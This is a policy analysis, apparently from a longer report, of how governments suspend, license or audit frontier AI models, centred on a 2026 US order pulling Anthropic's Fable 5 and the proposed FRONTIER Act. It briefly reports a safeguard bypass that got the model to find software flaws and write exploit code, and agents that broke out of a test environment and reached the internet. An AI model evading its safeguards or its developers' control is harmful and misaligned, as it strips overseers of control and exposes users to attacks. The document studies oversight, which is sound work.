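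The police also found that most operators had concentrated on preventing inappropriate answers and lacked verifiable controls on data and outputs. This is roughly what one would expect when the regime's clearest pass marks are for answers. The assessment includes training data, but assessors can learn little from a sample of 4,000 items about who labelled the rest. The police may have chosen to inspect companies they already suspected, so the 60 percent figure may not apply to all providers.

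Many offending products may never have entered the register. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, records that a separate campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products by July 2026. This is more than six times the number of services and apps that had completed either procedure by October, though the campaign also covered other violations.

### Eighteen days in June

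Chinese companies know that they have to file, whereas Anthropic learned three days after releasing its models that it needed a licence.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected cyber defenders |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for access by foreign nationals; Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
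| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, a customer, sues the government |
| 26 June | The department exempts listed organisations for Mythos 5; OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

The two products share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and Mythos 5 has fewer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. In one case, Fable also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

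The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, such letters usually concern exports of chips or chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, and often come before public rules. They take effect without the public comment that a new rule normally needs.

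In this letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for hundreds of millions of people, whose use was mostly harmless.

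Customers would have had trouble too. A company might know which employees log in to Claude, but its coding tools and automated agents may send requests to the model without anyone choosing it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace all such connections, including software that automatically adopts the latest model.

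### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown that users could get past Fable's safeguards. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He described the export control as a last resort. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his account alongside the company's.

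Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials gave the company only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique for bypassing the model's safeguards was essentially to ask it to read and repair some code. Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a widely used product, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new frontier model. It supported a power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statute to set out a fair and open process for using it.

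The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that, according to a source who spoke to *Fortune*, Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security. But the same report says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the point with senior officials in several calls. Anthropic may well have known that officials were worried without knowing that a licence requirement was coming.

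On the technical question, Anthropic has the stronger published evidence. It repeated the exploit demonstration on eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the exploit. Several weaker models also found the flaws described in the Amazon report. If those results are right, withdrawing Fable barely hindered an attacker who had read the report. However, the results come from the company under restriction, and they show only that this technique was ordinary, which does not rule out a worse one.

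The government has published no comparable tests. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an official evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that other agencies had not reviewed the letter because none was required to, and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did such assessments. The centre later tested Fable's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the first letter was urgent.

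Anthropic regained access partly by training a new classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. A week into the ban, the blogger Zvi had argued in *AI #173* that nobody could truly fix the problem, because a model that repairs code well must be able to find its flaws. The classifier blocks only that one technique, so it doesn't disprove his argument.

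### Whether a model is "technology" and access an export

The Commerce Department can require a licence only for something the export laws cover. Its letter therefore depended on the claims that the models were controlled "technology" and that letting a foreigner use them was an export.

American law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. A blueprint for a missile part is a clear example, because the part is the other item. Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify any item for which Fable or Mythos was necessary, and that the department had never before treated a model itself as technology. Biden's abandoned rule covered weights. The regulations' definition of technology does mention "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and plainly did not refer to AI.

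Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have wanted to control.

| Object | Case for treating it as an export | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | They are the technology itself | Customers never receive them |
| Dangerous answers | Instructions for a cyberattack may be information necessary to use a controlled item | Most answers have nothing to do with attacks |
| Any access to the running model | It prevents dangerous answers before anyone obtains them | Officials had long treated remote use as a service |

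The letter took the broadest option. It relied on the concept of a "deemed export", under which giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A deemed export requires a "release", and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is not one. In a 2016 rule, the department explained that potential access to technology is not a release unless the access reveals the technology. Fable's users see its answers, not its weights, architecture or source code.

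The department's earlier opinions on cloud software support the same conclusion, as does the pending Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026. Congress would have little need to grant a power that the department already had, though legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

The government could argue that ordinary access might gradually reveal the technology, because a foreign company could use it to distil the model. *Harvard Law Review* answers with an analogy to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Programmers can sometimes work backwards from object code to something like the source code, yet the rules expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. If that laborious recovery does not make object code a release, distillation should not make an ordinary chat one. The analogy is good but imperfect, because distillation may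 give a rival much of a model's ability without recovering its weights.

The letter's geographical reach was also a problem. One of its two legal grounds concerns military and intelligence users linked to particular countries, including China and Russia. Officials had some reason to fear that such users would want Mythos, but the letter applied equally to people without those links, such as a nurse in Toronto. The other ground allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process attached to that power (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

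The department's legal case was probably strongest for foreign employees who could handle the weights and weakest for foreign customers who could only type prompts. Yet Anthropic's foreign employees were among the first people the department exempted.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) records Legion's claim that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that the model's answers were informational materials, which a separate sanctions law protects from government control.

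Legion dropped the case after access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes its lawyer as saying that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". No judge has decided whether access to a model is an export, so the department can make the same claim in another letter.

The courts would have struggled to help in time. In March, Anthropic had sued over a different matter, the Pentagon's decision to label it a risk to military supply chains. Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) dates that suit to 9 March and the first order in Anthropic's favour to 26 March, 17 days later. A court that moved equally fast for Legion would have ruled on 10 July, more than a week after Fable returned.

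That earlier dispute also affected how people read the June letter. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that some observers saw the letter as further punishment of a company the administration disliked. Dean Ball, a former Trump official and co-author of the proposal to regulate frontier developers as companies, could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about security. The public record doesn't establish the motive. A published standard would have made the suspicion much easier to test, because outsiders could have checked whether other companies' models met it.

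### Release by list

On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". For four days, some users could use Mythos 5 while Fable, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable to everyone. This makes sense if officials trusted the listed users more than the safeguards, but it fits poorly with a law that supposedly controlled the model itself.

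Within two days of the order, more than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals had asked for both models back, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. CEPA, a Washington think tank, also concluded that the order had hurt defenders, who had no transition period before losing a tool for finding flaws, while attackers could turn to other models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that some European politicians called the American power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

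The final letter of 30 June withdrew the licence requirement for both models. According to Sobhan, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could restore the restrictions if the company broke those commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic formally no longer needed a licence, but it remained subject to conditions, much like a permit holder.

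### OpenAI's voluntary preview

As far as is publicly known, OpenAI never received such a letter. It showed GPT-5.6 to the government before release and agreed to a limited preview when officials asked. Quartz traced the request to the White House's cyber policy office and its science and technology office. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been working with officials since before the Anthropic order, and that Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick two days before the preview.

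Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. The company also complained that such a process "keeps the best tools" from users, businesses and cyber defenders, according to Axios. It hoped that cooperation would lead to a wider release within weeks, which it did in July.

In July, Kessler told Congress that companies knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path, which showed the pressure behind such cooperation. The request to OpenAI was still less disruptive than the letter to Anthropic because it came before the model's public release, so nobody had to switch off a product that customers already used.

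### The two regimes compared

| | China's filing | US export order |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A public service with a filing number | Access by foreign nationals to two named models |
| Notice | General rules since 2023 | A private letter with immediate effect |
| Speed | About two months on average in Beijing | A ban within hours; 18 days to lift it |
| Evidence | Samples of questions with fixed pass marks | No published standard |
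| Changes | Provider retests; few changes reach the public record | Negotiated case by case |
| Appeal | No separate procedure in the Interim Measures | Private talks; a customer's suit ended without a ruling |

China defines its regulated object more usefully than the United States does, although "able to influence public opinion" is vague. A provider of a public chatbot can assume it must file, and an app developer can look up whether a model has a filing number. The American letter named its models exactly, but made their legal treatment depend on a fact about each user that Anthropic could not observe. It also left unclear whether a lightly retrained Fable under a new name would have fallen outside the letter, or whether the department would have promptly sent another to cover it.

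The American method was far faster, and officials who believe that hundreds of millions of people have just received a tool for cyberattacks cannot spend two months on a questionnaire. But speed makes acting on weak evidence more harmful, because a mistake takes effect before anyone can correct it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States lacks both a trusted process for evaluating such risks and proportionate remedies. The June episode supports this criticism, since a narrower order could have required Anthropic to block the reported technique within a few days and left the rest of Fable running.

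China's 1,245 filings are good evidence that a state can check large numbers of services before release if it uses local offices and standard tests. The filings do not show that officials can recognise a dangerous model, because the published tests barely cover dangerous abilities. Without the number of refusals, nobody can calculate how often the regime blocks a harmless service.

The American case shows that a government can stop access to a hosted model within hours when the developer obeys. It is less clear whether the ban prevented any harm, since nobody has published evidence of an attack that it stopped. The ban was also a poor test of licensing because Anthropic got its models back through an exemption and a withdrawal. The public therefore never learned what a licence application would have had to contain, who would have judged it, or what standard it would have had to meet.

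Both regimes also depend on someone who runs a service and can be told to stop, so neither can control copies of a model that people have already downloaded. In China, a person who runs such a copy at home offers no service to the public, so they have nothing to file.

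## Suspension powers and licensed auditors as alternatives

A licensing authority has to judge a model before the public has used it. Under an alternative design, a developer can release a model without approval, but outside auditors inspect the developer regularly and the state can order it to stop. Officials then act only against the few models that appear dangerous, and they can draw on evidence from actual use. The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed American version of this design.

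### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The Secretary of Commerce could keep a model suspended only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

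- gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and falls in share prices. It may also exclude some serious crimes. If a thief used a model to steal $2 billion and approved each step, the clause on unsupervised acts would not apply, because a person would have overseen the model. The clause on weapons might still apply if the model had written the attack software.

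The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, the risk must be present or impending, but the harm can be further off. A model that can guide a novice through making a virus would qualify today even if nobody could finish the work for a year. A developer would object that every existing risk is present, so this reading makes "imminent" meaningless. The literal reading makes the power much more useful against dangers that develop slowly, but also gives the Secretary far more discretion.

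### Orders of 45 and 90 days

1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this by explaining in writing why the danger is too close. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days.
2. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to request an expedited hearing. The Secretary must disclose all the information behind the order, bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it, and must decide within 30 days of the request.
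3. **Final order.** The Secretary makes the full finding in writing, with facts and reasons. If the department has published relevant test methods, it must apply them and attach the results. The order lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.
4. **Court review.** The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within 10 days. The order normally stays in force during the case. The court can set it aside only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.
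5. **Rescission.** The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets its stated conditions or the risk has passed.

Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day. A person who did so wilfully could also go to prison for up to 10 years.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March and the developer requests a hearing on 6 March. The Secretary must decide by 5 April. If the decision comes that day, the provisional order lapses on 12 April unless a final order replaces it first. A final order issued on 10 April would last until 9 July, so the model could be off the market for 130 days before the Secretary had to justify the order again.

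The burden of proof is lighter than it sounds, because the Secretary can choose the hearing officer and makes the final decision. No court can review a provisional order until there is a final one, except to hear a claim that the power itself is unconstitutional. The export licence requirement that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June 2026 lasted 18 days. A provisional order could have had the same effect and then lapsed, apparently with no judge able to review it. But the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts, and Anthropic would have been entitled to the evidence in a hearing.

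An order can also be narrower than the June letter, applying only to certain users, uses or means of access, or only while a specified safeguard is missing. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions of the model, and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer could not escape the order by lightly retraining the model and renaming it.

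However, the power covers only frontier models, so under the Act the Secretary could not suspend a model below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, no matter how dangerous it proved.

The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. The clause applies only above the same compute threshold, so officials could still use improvised export letters against smaller models. They could also use these letters against a frontier model if they gave a different reason, such as its value to a foreign army.

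### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. It uses the FRONTIER Act's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The list omits chemical and nuclear weapons.

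Nathan Calvin, quoted by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected most to what the department would have to prove. To suspend a model, it would need to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not defer to its view. The judge would also have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer and others, but would not be instructed to consider the harm from leaving the model running. Calvin also read the draft as barring states from suspending models themselves.

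Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that a power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, and that courts can act quickly, as they do over urgent workplace dangers. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi answers that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so officials should suspend a model first and argue the case afterwards. He adds that workplace safety law already comes close to this, because a judge can issue a temporary order before the employer is notified.

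That comparison suggests that the main problem is requiring a judge to rule out every alternative before acting, rather than involving a judge in the first place. A judge who can act within hours on preliminary evidence would be nearly as fast as the Secretary.

There is also a reasonable case for distrusting the Secretary. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act but "pretty reasonable". The draft weakens the emergency power and the power to make rules, which he points out are the two that a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse. As an example from 2026, Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk while the Commerce Department had an agreement to test the same company's models before release.

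A better rule would let the Secretary suspend a model immediately, but the suspension would end after a week unless a judge confirmed it. This would keep the speed of the FRONTIER Act and remove the Act's 45-day period without review.

Anthropic has said it will revise the draft. *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), a Russian report, dates the promise to 18 October and lists the risk thresholds and the approach to blocking models among the points under review. It also reports an objection from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who argued that the draft's lower threshold for counting a system as a frontier model could affect much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups.

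### The European power

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and can turn any commitments the provider offers into binding ones.

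| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | European Commission |
| Harm required | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Same figures, fewer routes | No fixed amount |
| Can stop internal use | Yes | Yes | Only if that use counts as placing the model on the EU market |

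On paper, the Commission's power is the broadest of the three, because it does not depend on a minimum number of deaths and the Commission can also use it to enforce the ordinary duties on documentation and copyright. It is weaker against a laboratory in California that uses a dangerous prototype only for its own research. The Commission has been able to use this power since August 2026, but no restriction or withdrawal of a model is publicly known.

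### Licensing the auditor instead of the model

A power to suspend is useful only if officials learn about the danger. The FRONTIER Act therefore requires each very large developer to hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor that holds a federal licence. Licensing auditors avoids many of the difficulties of defining a model, because an auditor has a name, a staff and a written method, while further training can change a model enough that it may count as a different one.

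An applicant for a licence must submit a plan that sets out its tests, its procedure for recommending repairs, the qualifications of its staff and how it will keep its methods up to date. The official in charge must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. The official must revoke the licence if:

- the plan was materially misleading, or the auditor seriously departs from it
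- a change compromises the auditor's independence
- the auditor's methods become obsolete
- the auditor breaks its duties under the Act
- models that it verified lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient repair that the developer failed to make

The exception in the last ground is fair, but it gives auditors a reason to protect themselves by reporting every conceivable flaw. Officials could then struggle to find the serious ones.

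An auditor reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. It must send a further report within seven days if it decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary must consider an emergency order but need not issue one.

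Auditors judge whether safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model should bring benefits worth $200 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model passes. If it is 5 percent, the expected loss is $250 billion and the model fails. Nobody can reliably tell a 1 percent chance of such a catastrophe from a 5 percent chance, and the standard lets a more profitable model be more dangerous. The licensing official still has to approve a method for making these judgements, so licensing auditors only postpones the question of what makes a model safe.

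Failing the assessment does not take a model off the market either. The developer must describe how it will respond, and the auditor must give an opinion on whether that response is adequate. The bill itself does not require the developer to make the recommended repairs, although the department's rules must cover when corrective action becomes mandatory. A developer might therefore keep selling a model that its own auditor considers inadequately protected, unless the danger is imminent.

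### Who pays the auditor

The bill does not specify who pays a verification organisation. It requires the developer to "retain" one, which suggests that the developer pays, and it leaves conflict-of-interest rules to the department. The bill allows a large developer to pay for the separate yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework, but forbids linking payment to the result. Anthropic's draft similarly restricts payment to evaluators, who would register with the department but need no licence.

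Even if payment by result is banned, auditors are still under pressure to please their clients. An auditor with two equally large clients would lose half its income if one left, and that client could hire a competitor. Bullock expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Cimino acknowledged the problem, which he called "evaluator shopping", and said Anthropic was working on ways to prevent it.

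Defenders of the FRONTIER Act can point to several safeguards. An auditor that is too lenient with a client may lose its licence and therefore all its clients. The developer cannot suppress an unfavourable report, because the government receives it at the same time. Officials can order an extra assessment to check an earlier one, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the verification organisations were still independent.

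These safeguards are substantial, but officials may hesitate to revoke a licence when only three or four organisations can do the work. The bill also protects auditors from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few firms might accept the work without that protection, since one claim could bankrupt them, but it leaves loss of the licence as the main penalty for a careless auditor.

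Under a safer arrangement, developers would pay a levy and the department would assign each auditor for a fixed term. Large developers already pay a registration fee under the Act, so a levy would not need an entirely new system.

### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 also uses outside auditors, but no licence or emergency order backs it. National Law Review describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees both. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty or penalty. It does suggest that Congress or regulators might one day turn the steps into law.

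*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates the companies later agreed on. Each company must form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and the companies aim to have held a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for completing any work, so a company could meet the December requirement to hire one just by signing a contract.

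The accord also does not specify who qualifies as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality, for example if one hired the firm that had designed its controls. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave this gap. It also does not require the companies to publish their assessment results, so outsiders may never be able to compare them.

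### When the danger comes to light too late

The Hugging Face break-in is a useful test of the FRONTIER Act's reporting rule. One of OpenAI's teams saw agents reach the internet in late May 2026, almost two months before the company discovered the full intrusion. The Act classes loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, which a developer must report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. If the models were above the compute threshold, OpenAI would arguably have had to report in May.

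An emergency order would have been harder to justify. The intrusion caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The legal test concerns the harm that might follow, so the Secretary could have argued that agents able to break out of a test might attack something more important, but there was little evidence for that in late May. The department could still have ordered an extra assessment of OpenAI, because the Act allows one after any critical safety incident, even without a finding of catastrophic risk. An auditor might then have checked whether the test environment was properly sealed.

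This early warning depends on the developer's size. Only very large developers need a verification organisation, so nobody has a duty to refer a smaller company's model to the Secretary. The bill also does not give the department a general power to demand documents or search premises. If a smaller company does not recognise its own incident, officials may learn of it from the victim.

Legislators may close some of these gaps. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought in August to add rules on containing models during tests. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Lori Trahan is reworking the bill and may proceed without Jay Obernolte, its Republican co-author. Her version would widen incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their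 successors.

### What only prior consent can do

An order to suspend a model works only on people whom officials can find and have legal authority over. Orders under the FRONTIER Act bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. They do not bind someone who downloaded the weights and acts independently, even though the order nominally covers every modified copy of the model.

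Suppose a dangerous model causes 1 unit of harm a day, and officials notice after 20 days and issue a suspension order 4 days later. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, the total harm is 24 units. If the developer has published the weights and people use them for 600 days, the total is about 600 units, and the order prevents almost none of it. A pre-release review that caught half of such models would prevent an average of 12 units of harm for each hosted model and 300 for each published one. The case for prior consent is therefore far stronger for open weights, even if the review is no better at detecting danger in them.

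Defenders of suspension reply that the Secretary can act before a model is published. An emergency order can apply to development and internal use, so it could forbid a developer to release the weights of a model already known to be dangerous. This can work when the danger is known before release, but a developer can publish its report on a new model on the same day as the weights, which may leave officials no time to read it.

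Suspending a hosted model does not always undo the harm it has caused. If a model gives one user working instructions for a pathogen, the user still has them after the model is switched off the next day. Suspension works best against harm that builds up over many uses, such as repeated small cyberattacks, because officials can stop most of it after seeing the first cases.

Prior consent also shifts the burden of proof from the Secretary to the developer. Under a suspension power, a model stays available when nobody can tell whether it is dangerous, because the Secretary cannot prove an imminent risk. Under a permit system, the developer has to produce the evidence before going ahead. That burden is too heavy for an ordinary chatbot update, but reasonable for publishing the weights of a model that has done well on a test of weapons-related skills, or for first running a highly capable model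 with its safeguards off.

A waiting period would achieve part of this without a licence. The FRONTIER Act could require developers to submit their risk report 30 days before publishing the weights of any frontier model. The Secretary would then have a month to issue an order before publication, while it could still be effective. If the developer heard nothing in that time, it could publish the weights.
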